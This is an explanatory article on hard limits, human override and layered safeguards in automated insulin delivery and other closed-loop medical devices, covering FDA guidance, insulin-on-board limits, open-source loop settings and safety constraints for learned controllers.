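# Hard limits, human override and layered safeguards in AI-controlled medical devices

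## How a device that adjusts treatment by itself works

A closed-loop medical device measures a patient and automatically adjusts treatment in response. The most familiar kind, an automated insulin system, reads glucose every few minutes and raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin from a pump. Regulators call such a machine a physiologic closed-loop controlled device. The main American text on the subject is a guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023).

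Automation can deliver treatment faster and more consistently than a busy clinician. It also spares patients many small decisions, since a system that acts every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day. But it removes the person who used to check each dose before it was given, and the safeguards around closed-loop devices exist largely to replace that check.

*The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, a review of automated breathing support, reserves the term "physiological closed-loop control" for devices that regulate a variable in the patient, such as the oxygen level in the blood. A ventilator that holds the oxygen it delivers at a concentration chosen by a doctor does not qualify, because it constantly corrects its own output rather than a variable in the patient.

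### The loop

The loop has four parts. A sensor measures the patient. A controller, which is an algorithm, compares the measurement with a target and computes a treatment command. An actuator, such as a pump or a gas blender, carries out the command. The patient's body responds, which changes the next measurement. Meals, surgery, movement and other drugs also affect the body, and the controller can usually detect them only through the sensor.

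The sensor often measures a stand-in for the quantity that matters. FDA notes that for newborns on oxygen, the aim is to control the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, but continuous blood sampling may be impossible, so the device has to rely on a pulse oximeter on the skin. Any difference between the oximeter reading and the arterial value leads to an error in the treatment.

DBLG2 is an Android app that runs an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. FDA (2025) cleared it on 19 December 2025. Its French manufacturer, Diabeloop, described the steps in one cycle of the loop in detail in the summary it filed.

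1. A sensor worn on the body sends a glucose reading to the phone.
2. The app combines the reading with the patient's profile, past insulin delivery and any meal or exercise the patient has declared. From these it predicts glucose up to five hours ahead and insulin delivery up to two hours ahead.
3. It compares the prediction with a target, 110 mg/dL unless the user has chosen another value between 100 and 130. It then raises, lowers or suspends the basal rate, which is the slow background flow of insulin, or adds a small correction dose.
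4. The pump receives the command and delivers the insulin. Under the FDA regulation for this class of controller, the software must keep a record of each command and of the pump's confirmation.
5. Five minutes later the next reading arrives, and the calculation starts again.

The control problem is hard because insulin under the skin acts slowly. The same file lists the action of rapid-acting insulin as lasting about six hours, so at any moment some of the insulin from the last 72 commands may still be working. Engineers call delivered insulin that has not yet acted "insulin on board." A controller that ignored it would keep dosing while glucose was still high, and the patient's glucose would fall too low two hours later.

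The pump also cannot remove insulin it has already delivered; it can only withhold more. When DBLG2 predicts hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) that even a zero basal rate would not prevent, it relies on the patient to act. It displays a request to eat a calculated amount of carbohydrate, and below 55 mg/dL it sounds an alarm.

Nearly all commercial systems are "hybrid", meaning that they adjust insulin between meals and overnight but rely on the user to tell them about meals. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of the technology and of users' experience with it, attributes this to insulin's slow absorption, because a dose that starts only when glucose rises comes too late for a meal.

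Devices in other fields use the same loop with different measurements and treatments. A closed-loop anaesthesia machine adjusts the anaesthetic in response to the gas the patient breathes out or to electrical activity in the brain. A closed-loop ventilator changes the oxygen fraction or airway pressure in response to blood oxygen or exhaled carbon dioxide. A blood-pressure system adjusts the flow of fluid or of drugs that constrict blood vessels to keep the measured pressure near a target. An adaptive nerve stimulator adjusts its electrical pulses in response to a signal it records from the body. Two such loops on one patient can disturb each other. For example, deepening anaesthesia also lowers blood pressure, and a blood-pressure controller then works against the anaesthesia controller.

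### Rule-based, model-based and learned controllers

A rule-based controller follows a table or a set of if-then rules that people wrote, usually from clinical guidelines. Anyone can read the rules, but they may still mislead in a new setting. FDA gives the example of a controller that uses a fixed table from a study in which an infusion was adjusted once an hour. If the controller applies the table more often, it is giving a different treatment, and the manufacturer has to consider how the more frequent adjustments affect the patient. Rules can still handle a good deal of treatment. In *Closed-loop automated critical care as proof-of-concept study for resuscitation*, a rule-based system gave fluid and vessel-tightening drugs to pigs in shock and kept them out of low blood pressure about 85% of the time.

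A model-based controller uses equations for how the body responds. In model predictive control, the usual form, the software simulates many possible sequences of doses and chooses the one with the lowest cost. A typical cost is

J = Σ (predicted glucose − target)² + λ Σ (change in dose)²

where λ sets how strongly the controller avoids abrupt changes. The software delivers only the first dose of the winning sequence, and at the next reading it solves the whole problem afresh.

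An older method fits neither description well. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control computes the dose from the error e, the distance of glucose from its target:

dose = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The three terms stand for the present error, the accumulated past error and the speed of change, and engineers tune the constants K. The formula is transparent and robust, but *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, notes that it reacts only after glucose has changed.

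In a learned controller, training on data or simulated patients produces the rules that convert measurements into doses, typically as a neural network. People don't write these rules and can't read them afterwards as they would a table.

For insulin, it is fairly clear which of these methods approved devices use. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, another review from 2026, counts three main classes of algorithm in the systems on sale, and *Closed-loop systems* identifies them as model predictive control, PID and fuzzy logic. Fuzzy logic is a rule-based method that allows in-between values. According to *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*, developers of the fuzzy logic algorithms aimed to reproduce the decisions that diabetes clinicians would make from the same glucose data.

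Several approved products adapt to their user. The iLet, an FDA-cleared pump system, starts from body weight alone and adjusts itself from there. DBLG2 has a "self-learning module" that uses the patient's history to revise its settings for meals, corrections and the basal rate. Retuning the settings of a fixed algorithm is a much smaller step than training a network to choose doses, but both are called AI. Innolitics, which republishes FDA clearance files, tags DBLG2 "AI/ML", while Diabeloop's own comparison table lists the algorithm type as "predictive control".

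A device's regulatory category does not show how it calculates doses. The class "interoperable automated glycemic controller" covers any software that calculates doses and commands a pump to deliver them, whatever the method of calculation. It includes Insulet's Omnipod 6 algorithm, which FDA (2026) cleared in June, as well as DBLG2 and Medtronic's SmartGuard, which FDA (2026) cleared in February.

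Neural-network controllers have been used in patients only in small trials. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven, using a definition of AI broad enough to include adaptive dose calculators. In one of the seven, Pryor and colleagues replaced a model predictive controller with a compact neural network and tested it on six adults for a week. The network in effect copied its predecessor. 99% of its small doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units of insulin, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. A week-long trial in six people can show that a design is workable, but not how often it fails.

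Reinforcement learning, in which software improves its dosing by trial and error to maximize a reward, is further from clinical use. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) attribute the delay to problems with safety and training efficiency.

An "AI-controlled" insulin device on sale in 2026 most likely uses a predictive or rule-based controller, perhaps with a component that adjusts the controller's settings. Some doubt remains because manufacturers do not disclose the details of their algorithms. The reviews cover only insulin systems, so they do not show what runs inside approved ventilators and anaesthesia machines.

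### Degrees of automation

How much a device does by itself is separate from how it calculates, so a device that follows a simple rule can act alone, and one that uses a large neural network can be limited to giving advice.

At the lowest level of automation, the software advises and a person acts. In one trial that Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed, Ying and colleagues tested a machine-learning system that recommended insulin doses to doctors for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Over five days, these patients spent 76.4% of the time in range (glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL), compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses were set by senior specialists. The doctors adopted 98.9% of the recommendations. This result supports the quality of the advice, but because every dose went through a doctor, it is not evidence about a device that doses alone.

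At the next level of automation, the device prepares an action and carries it out only after a person approves. For example, when a patient using DBLG2 enters the carbohydrates in a meal, the app displays a dose, and the pump delivers it only after the patient confirms.

The next arrangement is action under supervision, where the device acts first and a person watches and can step in. The clearest example is an anaesthetist beside a closed-loop anaesthesia machine. DBLG2's changes to the basal rate also fit this description, at least in principle. Diabeloop rules out the app for people who cannot notice alerts and alarms, so the design assumes a supervisor, but that person is asleep for a third of the day.

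Fewer devices act without supervision. A pacemaker comes close, because the wearer doesn't approve each pulse or know when one is coming. FDA listed pacemakers among closed-loop technologies when it published the draft of its guidance. In the neural-network trial with six adults, the system could run without meal announcements, but staff still monitored remotely.

The degree of automation can differ between decisions within one device. DBLG2 advises on carbohydrates, waits for approval before giving a meal dose, and adjusts the basal rate by itself. FDA likewise ties the level of automation to the user's part in "a particular decision". A safeguard that relies on a person's approval therefore covers DBLG2's meal doses but not its basal rate.

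### What a bad command meets on its way to the patient

Suppose a glucose sensor drifts and reports 300 mg/dL in a patient whose true value is 90. The controller works as designed and orders a large correction dose.

The first obstacle is a safety filter, software that checks each command during use and blocks or alters unsafe ones. It might cancel the correction dose because the insulin on board is already sufficient. But if the filter takes its glucose value from the same faulty sensor, it may not detect the error. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats two safeguards in this way.

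When a person enters or approves a dose, the device can apply a soft limit, which is a bound that triggers a warning the user can override. A hospital infusion pump, for example, displays a warning when a nurse enters a dose above the usual range for that drug, and the nurse can confirm the dose and continue. Soft limits do little in the automatic part of a loop, because the controller sends commands directly to the pump and there is no user to warn.

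A hard limit is a bound on treatment that neither the controller nor the ordinary user can cross during use. FDA gives the example of a machine that blends oxygen and anaesthetic gas, where the controller should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the share in ordinary air. For insulin, a cap on the hourly dose applies whatever the sensor reading. The cap limits the harm from a wrong dose but doesn't ensure that the dose is right.

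If the device detects a fault, it stops automatic control and enters its fallback mode. DBLG2, for example, returns to the patient's pre-programmed basal rate when it loses contact with the sensor or the pump. Lost contact is easy to detect, but a sensor that keeps sending plausible but false numbers is much harder to detect, and if the device misses the fault, it stays in automatic control.

The last safeguard is a person, who can override the device by deliberately replacing its action or warning with their own decision. For example, a patient feels unwell, checks a drop of blood, finds a glucose level of 90 mg/dL and switches off the automatic mode. DBLG2 then runs the same basal pattern as after a lost signal, but here the patient, not the device, detected the problem. When the person takes control from that point on, it is called a takeover.

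These safeguards work only if the command passes through them. In a bypass, someone uses the device in a way that leaves the safeguards off. For example, a nurse might program an infusion pump without its drug library, the stored list of drugs and dose limits. This differs from overriding a warning because no warning could appear.

### The FDA guidance and IEC 60601-1-10

FDA issued its guidance on 29 September 2023, after a public workshop in 2015 and a draft in December 2021. *Regulatory Considerations for Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Medical Devices* (Parvinian, Scully and colleagues, 2018) describes the workshop. The guidance is not binding. FDA uses "should" for recommendations, and a manufacturer may take another route that satisfies the law. Regulations set the binding requirements. One regulation for insulin controllers requires proof that therapy stays safe when communication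 with the pump or sensor is lost.

The FDA guidance covers design, including constraints on what the device delivers and what happens after a fault. It also covers non-clinical testing (on the bench, in computer models and in animals), tests with users, and labelling. It gives no specific recommendations for clinical studies and does not address device classification. It applies only partly to implanted devices such as pacemakers and nerve stimulators, because spending years inside a body raises additional questions.

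FDA states that its guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and it asks manufacturers to discuss the design and test plan for controllers that use machine learning with the agency. The guidance lists what an application should describe: the model, the training process, how the data were divided between training and testing, and how closely the patients in the data resemble the intended patients. FDA sets no threshold there that a learned controller has to meet and leaves much to discussions between the agency and each company.

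For the engineering, FDA relies on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers, and refers manufacturers to it on fallback modes, alarms, data logging and the analysis of disturbances. The standard covers learned controllers, since the scope published by ANSI, the American standards institute, includes adaptive, fuzzy and neural-network types as well as simpler ones.

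The current text, edition 1.2, is the 2007 standard with amendments from 2013 and 2020, and it is the edition FDA cites. ISO's *IEC/AWI 60601-1-10* lists a second edition as under development. ISS's *IEC 60601-1-10 ED2*, the project page of the Serbian standards institute, shows that the new edition completed the working draft stage on 3 December 2025, with a committee draft due on 28 May 2026.

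## Hard limits on dose and energy

The difficulty with a hard limit is deciding what to restrict and where to set it. FDA lists four kinds of constraint for manufacturers to consider and notes that not all of them apply to every device.

### What a limit can bound

The most familiar kind of hard limit is an upper or lower bound on delivery at any moment. The 21% oxygen floor for an anaesthetic machine is a lower bound. An upper bound for a drug may come from its label, and FDA asks manufacturers to describe how the controller keeps delivery consistent with that label, for example with a maximum rate and a maximum total over time.

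The pump also has a physical maximum flow rate, which can cause a problem called windup in a PID controller. While the pump runs at full flow and glucose stays high, the accumulated-error term keeps growing, and it then keeps the dose high after glucose has come down. A common remedy is to freeze the term whenever the output reaches a limit.

FDA's second kind of constraint limits the total treatment delivered over time, including treatment that the body has received but not yet responded to. A limit on each dose cannot replace it, because a controller restricted to 0.33 units every five minutes can still deliver about 4 units in an hour.

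Limits on how quickly the dose can change are meant to reduce swings. The body responds with a delay, so a controller that raises the dose quickly tends to overshoot, cut back too far and repeat the cycle. In this context, FDA mentions critical damping, a tuning that brings the patient to the target as fast as possible without oscillation.

The list ends with overshoot and undershoot, which are limits on how far a variable may go past its target. If a blood-pressure controller has a target of 70 mmHg and the pressure climbs to 82 before settling, the overshoot is 12 mmHg. A device cannot enforce this limit the way it enforces a maximum dose, because it controls the patient's response only through the dose. Developers have to tune and test the controller until the response stays within the limit, or add a filter that predicts the outcome of each command.

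### Estimating insulin on board

For insulin, the total that matters most is the insulin on board. No sensor in these systems measures it. The software estimates it from the record of past doses and an assumption about how fast insulin acts. Hu and Li (2015), in *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control*, use a common model with two compartments:

dC₁/dt = u − K·C₁

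dC₂/dt = K·(C₁ − C₂)

insulin on board = C₁ + C₂

Here u is the rate of delivery, C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of insulin in two successive stages, and K sets how fast insulin moves through them. After a single dose D, the amount still on board at t minutes is D·(1 + Kt)·e^(−Kt).

The duration of insulin action, a setting that ranges from two to eight hours, determines K. Two hours after a dose of 1 unit, the estimated insulin on board is 0.54 units with a six-hour setting (K = 0.013 per minute), 0.32 units with a four-hour setting (K = 0.0195) and 0.05 units with a two-hour setting (K = 0.039).

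If the setting for how long insulin acts is too short, the software treats insulin as spent while it is still working and allows more insulin, which can cause hypoglycaemia. If it is too long, the patient gets too little insulin. Nobody can know the right value exactly. Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, cite estimates that insulin absorption varies by 10–30% within one person and by 20–50% between people. They add that clinicians and pump users often choose the setting badly because they misunderstand it.

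The estimate also depends on a complete record of doses. If a patient injects insulin with a pen while automatic mode is off, the pump does not record the dose. FDA therefore recommends that a device returning to automatic mode prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that the limits remain valid.

Limiting insulin on board can prevent a good deal of harm even when the estimate of it is rough, at least in simulation. Hu and Li simulated one patient eating three meals, with and without such a limit. The lowest glucose was 42 mg/dL without the limit and 73 mg/dL with it, while the highest was almost the same (211 and 215 mg/dL).

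### From insulin on board to a limit on the next dose

In *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy*, Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues (2022) show how a controller can turn this estimate into a limit. Their algorithm uses model predictive control to target a zone of glucose values instead of a single value. They adapted it for pregnancy, when the recommended glucose range narrows to 63–140 mg/dL.

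At each reading, the software first works out how much insulin the patient would need to come down to a reference value:

required insulin = (glucose − reference) / correction factor

The correction factor is the drop in glucose, in mg/dL, that one unit of insulin produces in this patient. The software then subtracts the insulin on board, and the controller may deliver up to the remainder on top of the basal rate. If nothing remains, it may deliver only the basal rate or less. For the controller's own doses, the software counts insulin on board relative to the basal profile, so normal basal delivery does not use up the allowance.

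Suppose a patient has a glucose of 220 mg/dL, a reference of 110 mg/dL and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit. The required insulin is (220 − 110) / 50 = 2.2 units. If 0.5 units are already on board, the controller may add up to 1.7 units above basal. If 2.5 units are on board, perhaps from a recent meal dose, it cannot add any, even though glucose is 220 mg/dL.

A second limit restricts how fast the controller can use this allowance. During the day, the dose in any five-minute step cannot exceed four times the basal dose for that step. The algorithm has a separate bound for the night. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, the basal dose per step is 1/12, or 0.083 units, and the cap is 0.333 units, of which 0.25 are above basal. Delivering the 1.7 units therefore takes seven steps (1.7 / 0.25 = 6.8), or about 35 minutes.

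This sum assumes that glucose stays at 220 and that none of the insulin wears off. In practice, the software recalculates the allowance every five minutes and counts each dose it has just given as insulin on board. If glucose starts to fall after 15 minutes, the software may never deliver the rest of the 1.7 units.

The two limits fail in different circumstances. The insulin-on-board limit depends on the glucose reading, the correction factor and the assumed decay of insulin, and an error in any of them can make the limit too high. The cap depends only on the basal rate. If the reading of 220 were false, the formula would still allow 1.7 units, but the cap would spread them over seven readings, and a correct reading in that time would reduce the amount allowed.

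A controller's cost function can also keep doses below its hard limits. In this algorithm, the cost function gives insulin above the basal rate a weight of 6,500 and insulin below it a weight of 100. This penalty discourages extra insulin, but a large enough predicted rise in glucose can outweigh it. The hard limits apply regardless of the prediction, because the software discards any plan that breaks them.

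Tuning the algorithm for pregnancy loosened the insulin-on-board limit in two ways. The team lowered the reference from 110 to 90 mg/dL, which raises the required insulin in the example from 2.2 to 2.6 units. They also shortened the decay curve for user-requested doses from four hours to three, so a meal dose stops restricting the controller sooner.

They tested the looser settings on ten virtual patients in 13 scenarios. Time in the pregnancy glucose range rose from 70.6% with the original settings to 80.8%. But in the scenario most prone to low glucose, in which patients started at 60 mg/dL and were unusually sensitive to insulin, time below 63 mg/dL also rose, from 4.0% to 6.8%. The team also changed the glucose targets and meal doses, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the looser limit.

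Doses that the user requests follow different rules. In the same algorithm, a patient who announces a meal receives a dose based on the carbohydrates, and the software may add a correction for high glucose. The correction cannot exceed 2 units, and at least two hours must have passed since the last correction. At 220 mg/dL, the pregnancy settings would give a correction of 2.6 units, which the cap reduces to 2. The formula does not cap the meal part of the dose in this way.

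Software that only advises on doses can use similar rules. Kavak, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *AIDCare*, describe a clinician-supervised dose calculator that subtracts insulin on board and has lockouts for hypoglycaemia. They have tested their platform only with synthetic patient profiles.

### Limits that adapt

A patient's need for insulin changes through the day, so a limit that suits the morning may be wrong by evening. Several research groups have designed limits that change over time.

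*Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) builds on an earlier design called the safety auxiliary feedback element, or SAFE layer, which is separate software around the controller. When insulin on board exceeds its limit, the layer raises the controller's glucose target. The glucose reading is then less far above the target, or below it, so the controller computes a smaller dose. The layer also accounts for how fast insulin on board is rising, so it can act shortly before the limit is reached. Because the layer changes only the target, engineers can add it to many kinds of controller.

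The first clinical version used one fixed limit for each patient, calculated for a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate, and 20 people with type 1 diabetes tried it. The dynamic rule-based algorithm replaces the fixed value with one that follows the patient's basal profile:

limit = m × (2 × basal rate) / (60 × K)

The term multiplied by m is the insulin on board that a steady basal flow produces. For a basal rate of 1 unit an hour and K = 0.013, it is 2.56 units. The multiplier m is 1.3 from 06:00 to 23:00 and 1.1 overnight, so the limit is 3.3 units during the day and 2.8 units overnight. These limits include basal insulin, so they are not comparable with the allowance in the pregnancy algorithm.

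After a meal, the software waits 1.5 minutes for every gram of carbohydrate, or 67.5 minutes for a 45 g meal, before it can raise the limit. If glucose is then above 150 mg/dL and the current insulin on board is higher than the usual limit, the software raises the limit to that amount. The higher limit stays in place until glucose falls below 140 mg/dL.

Bertachi and colleagues compared four arrangements over 14 simulated days in virtual adults who ate three meals a day and misjudged the carbohydrates in them by up to 15%. They counted a low-glucose event whenever glucose stayed below 70 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes.

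| Limit on insulin on board | Low-glucose events by day | Low-glucose events at night | Median daytime mean glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 11 | 117 |
| One fixed value | 4 | 4 | 136 |
| Follows the basal profile | 4 | 0 | 143 |
| Follows the basal profile and can rise after meals | 3 | 0 | 140 |

Having any limit provided nearly all of the protection. Adapting the limit eliminated the four remaining events at night, but the three versions performed almost equally during the day. The drawback was that daytime glucose averaged 23 mg/dL higher with the full algorithm than with no limit.

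All three events that remained under the full algorithm followed meal doses, probably because the virtual patients had overestimated their carbohydrates. The SAFE layer can stop the controller from adding insulin after such a dose, but it does not stop the user's dose itself, so it is not a hard limit in the strict sense.

Villa-Tamayo and colleagues' algorithm accounts for uncertainty in how long insulin acts. It runs the insulin-on-board model with K up to 30% above and below its usual value, which produces an upper and a lower curve. It then sets the limit at the upper curve, the lower curve or their midpoint, depending on glucose, how far the patient's response departs from the model's prediction, and how quickly both are changing.

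They tested this on ten virtual adults whose insulin needs varied by 30% over the day, with ten runs for each.

| Limit on insulin on board | Time below 70 mg/dL | Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | Time above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 83.8% | 2.4% |
| Always the midpoint | 5.8% | 61.9% | 32.5% |
| Adaptive | 0% | 92.7% | 6.3% |

In the second simulation study, the limit that did not adapt gave worse results than no limit on the usual measure, time in range. The fixed limit in the first study did well, probably because it left the controller more room. That limit was the insulin on board expected 90 minutes after a dose covering a 60 g meal plus an hour's basal insulin. Such a limit halts delivery for about 90 minutes after the meal but leaves considerable room at other times. The midpoint in the second study was an estimate of the insulin on board under the patient's ordinary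 treatment, so it left little room for extra insulin when the patient became resistant.

The software can also remove an adaptive limit that is still needed. One rule removes the limit if glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL and rising at an increasing rate, and the patient seems to need more insulin than the model predicts. A drifting sensor could produce the same pattern, so an adaptive limit needs a fixed outer limit that does not depend on the sensor. These studies did not test either adaptive algorithm in real patients, and their simulations did not include missed meal announcements.

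### The layered limits in OpenAPS

Commercial manufacturers rarely publish their limits, but actual values appear in the manuals of apps that use the dosing method of OpenAPS, an open-source design for an automated insulin system.

iAPS's *OpenAPS Main Settings* describes two ceilings on the basal rate. By default, the automatic rate can never exceed three times the highest basal rate in the patient's daily profile. It also cannot exceed four times the rate scheduled for the current time. The manual gives the example of a man whose scheduled rate is 1 unit an hour at 7 a.m. and whose highest rate, in the evening, is 2. The first ceiling is 6 units an hour all day. The second is 4 units an hour at 7 a.m. and 8 in the early evening. The lower figure applies at any moment, so the system can deliver up to 4 units an hour in the morning and 6 in the evening.

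AAPS, an Android app, has the user set a maximum basal rate. AAPS's *OpenAPS features* suggests four times the highest basal rate in the profile. The user also sets a maximum for total insulin on board. The suggested starting value is the average meal dose plus three times the highest basal rate, which is 8 units for someone with an average meal dose of 5 units and a highest basal rate of 1 unit an hour. When insulin on board exceeds the maximum, the loop stops dosing until the total falls below it.

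The app does not accept any value the user likes. AAPS sets hard limits on both settings according to the type of patient:

| Patient type | Highest basal rate the user can allow (units/hour) | Highest insulin on board the user can allow (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 2 | 3 |
| Teenager | 5 | 7 |
| Adult | 10 | 12 |
| Insulin-resistant adult | 12 | 25 |
| Pregnant | 25 | 40 |

Another limit applies to the small automatic doses that the system can give on top of the basal rate. According to AAPS, each dose can be no larger than the smallest of three amounts: the basal insulin for a set time such as 30 minutes, half of the insulin currently required, and the remaining allowance for insulin on board. Suppose the patient from the earlier example uses this system, and the software also calculates that 1.7 units are required. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, the three amounts are 0.5, 0.85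 and 7.5 units, so the system can give 0.5 units at once. It must then recalculate before giving more.

These layers catch different mistakes. If a user enters a maximum basal rate of 20 instead of 2.0, the limit for the patient type caps the rate. If the maximum is reasonable but the algorithm overreacts to one reading, the limit on a single dose applies. But the two multipliers, the suggested maximum and the 30-minute limit all depend on the basal profile. If the profile's rates are twice what they should be, all four double, and only the limits by patient type stay the same.

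### Amplitude bounds in adaptive brain stimulation

Adaptive deep brain stimulation applies the same idea to electrical energy. In people with Parkinson's disease, electrodes deep in the brain deliver pulses that ease stiffness, slowness and tremor, and they can also record the activity of nearby nerve cells. Activity in the beta band, roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, tends to be stronger when movement is slow and stiff. An adaptive stimulator raises the amplitude of its pulses when beta activity goes above a threshold and lowers it when the activity falls.

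The clinician sets a lower and an upper amplitude, and the controller can move only between them. To find the upper bound, the clinician raises the amplitude until side effects such as tingling, muscle contractions or slurred speech appear, then lowers it. The lower bound is an amplitude that still gives acceptable control of symptoms. If the bounds are 2.0 and 3.0 milliamps, the stimulator delivers no more than 3.0 milliamps however strong the beta signal becomes. The upper bound matters because movement, the heartbeat and the stimulation itself can contaminate the recording. The clinician may also limit how quickly the amplitude rises and falls.

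The lower bound matters more here than in an insulin system. An insulin pump can stop for a while when glucose is falling, and the patient still has insulin on board. But much of the effect of stimulation fades soon after the pulses stop, so a controller that dropped to zero could bring the tremor back within minutes. For the same reason, adaptive stimulation has no close counterpart to the insulin-on-board limit.

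Narrow bounds make the device easier to predict but leave it little room to adjust stimulation. If the clinician sets the upper and lower bounds to the same value, the device delivers ordinary constant stimulation.

### Who chooses a limit and who can change it

The limits in the examples so far come from several sources. The oxygen floor comes from human physiology and is the same for everyone. A drug label gives a limit for a population, and AAPS's table sets limits by broad patient type. Limits set as multiples of the basal rate are specific to each patient, and the limits on a brain stimulator come from testing the individual patient.

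A general limit is easier to defend and harder to tamper with, but it has to be high enough for the patient with the greatest need. A limit of 10 units an hour is safe enough for an adult who normally needs 8, but it would give very little protection to an adult who needs 0.5. Personal limits fit each patient more closely, but someone has to enter the settings correctly and keep them up to date.

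Some of those settings act as limits without looking like them. In the pregnancy algorithm, the patient's health-care provider prescribes the basal rate and the correction factor, and both determine what the controller may deliver. Anyone allowed to edit the correction factor can therefore, in effect, change the limit. If someone enters a correction factor of 25 instead of 50, the required insulin in the example becomes 4.4 units. With 0.5 units on board, the controller may then add 3.9 units above basal instead of 1.7.

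FDA asks manufacturers to state the range and increments of every setting that a user can adjust. It also asks them to consider whether doctors, nurses, patients or other caregivers will operate the device, and whether technicians can configure it. A hospital can keep limits in a drug library that the nurse at the bedside cannot edit. The patient operates a device worn at home and is often the only person present.

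A hard limit is weaker when users can change it, as they can in the open-source apps. In AAPS, the patient type is a setting in the preferences menu, so an adult who selects "pregnant" raises the highest permitted basal rate from 10 to 25 units an hour. Anyone with the skill can also edit the source code. The limits still catch typing errors and misjudged settings, but they cannot stop a user who is determined to exceed them.

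### The cost of a tight limit

Lowering the limit on insulin can harm patients by leaving them with too little. Prolonged high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and in a person with type 1 diabetes a serious lack of insulin can within hours cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the simulation by Villa-Tamayo and colleagues, the limit that stayed at the midpoint cut time with glucose below 70 mg/dL by about 8 percentage points but raised time above 180 mg/dL by 30 points.

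A limit can also become too tight without anyone changing it. Insulin needs rise steeply later in pregnancy. To simulate that stage, Ozaslan and colleagues reduced the insulin sensitivity parameters of their simulated patients by 67% and raised their basal rates by half. A cap set at four times the basal rate rises only if someone updates the basal rate, and a limit set as a fixed number of units stays at its first-trimester value even then.

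The patient may not notice that the device has reached a limit, since the pump is running normally. FDA recommends that the device inform the user when it approaches its safe operating limits or cannot control the variable, for example when delivery has stayed at the maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. The message gives the user a reason to check the infusion site, look for illness or ask for a review of the settings.

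When users have no legitimate way to get more insulin, some find a workaround. In a hybrid system, the simplest is to report a meal they have not eaten, which people with diabetes call entering phantom carbs. With a ratio of 1 unit to 10 g of carbohydrate, a false entry of 20 g produces a 2-unit dose. The limits on the controller do not stop this dose because it goes through the meal calculation.

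A false meal entry can affect later doses. A predictive controller that accounts for announced meals may plan more insulin for a predicted glucose rise that never comes. In the dynamic rule-based algorithm, an announced meal also allows the limit to increase, so 30 minutes after a false entry of 20 g, the software could raise the limit if glucose was still above 150. A device that adjusts its settings from the patient's history will also adjust them based on meals that did not happen.

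The usual defence is to limit how much carbohydrate a user can enter at once. The iAPS manual describes a maximum of 120 g and advises people who eat larger meals to raise it. This protects against a mistyped number, but the device cannot distinguish a false entry of 20 g from one for a real snack. FDA asks manufacturers to include foreseeable misuse in their risk analysis, and false entries are easy to foresee when the controller's limit regularly leaves patients with high glucose. Loosening that limit may then be safer than keeping it, because insulin that the controller delivers stays subject to the other limits.

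## Safety filters around learned controllers

The limits described so far, such as a cap of four times the basal rate, work the same way whether a neural network or a formula computes the dose. Developers of learned controllers often also try to make the controller safe by building the safety requirement into its training. This can reduce dangerous commands, but it does not create a hard limit, so the controller's commands still need to be checked during use.

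### What a constraint in training guarantees

The trial and error of reinforcement learning, usually in a simulator, produces a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state of the patient. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost for dangerous states and puts a ceiling on it:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ·Rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·Cₜ] ≤ d

Rₜ and Cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, γ is a factor that gives later steps less weight, d is the ceiling, and E is the average over many runs.

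A common way to enforce the ceiling is the Lagrangian method, which penalizes cost by an adjustable weight. The software runs the current policy, measures the average cost, and raises the weight if the average is above d or lowers it if the average is below. It then adjusts the policy to maximize reward minus the weighted cost, and repeats the process. The weight is used only during training. The finished policy is a network that turns measurements into actions, and nothing in it compares a proposed dose with d.

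Because the ceiling applies to an average, it can permit rare disasters. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies to manage simulated diabetes with a cost ceiling of 100. A person may lose consciousness at a glucose level of 40 mg/dL. By their formula, five minutes at a steady 40 mg/dL costs 3.29, and a whole day costs about 950. Each training episode lasted a simulated day. If the ceiling applies to the average cost per episode, a policy could leave the patient at 40 mg/dL for one day in ten and still comply, as long as the other nine days cost almost nothing. The reward would steer training away from such a policy, but the constraint alone would not rule it out. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) therefore warns that limits on expected cost may be insufficient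 in clinical use when a rare violation is severe.

Zhao advises against representing absolute clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because the optimization can accept the penalty in exchange for larger rewards elsewhere. If an overdose carries a penalty of 30 points and risking one gains 31 points, the policy that takes the risk scores higher.

The average also covers only the patients used in training. A policy trained on one group of patients adapts to their insulin sensitivity. If a new patient is twice as sensitive, a dose that satisfied the constraint in training may be an overdose, and the policy has no mechanism to block it.

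### Switching, projecting and masking

Safety filters differ mainly in what happens to a command that fails the check.

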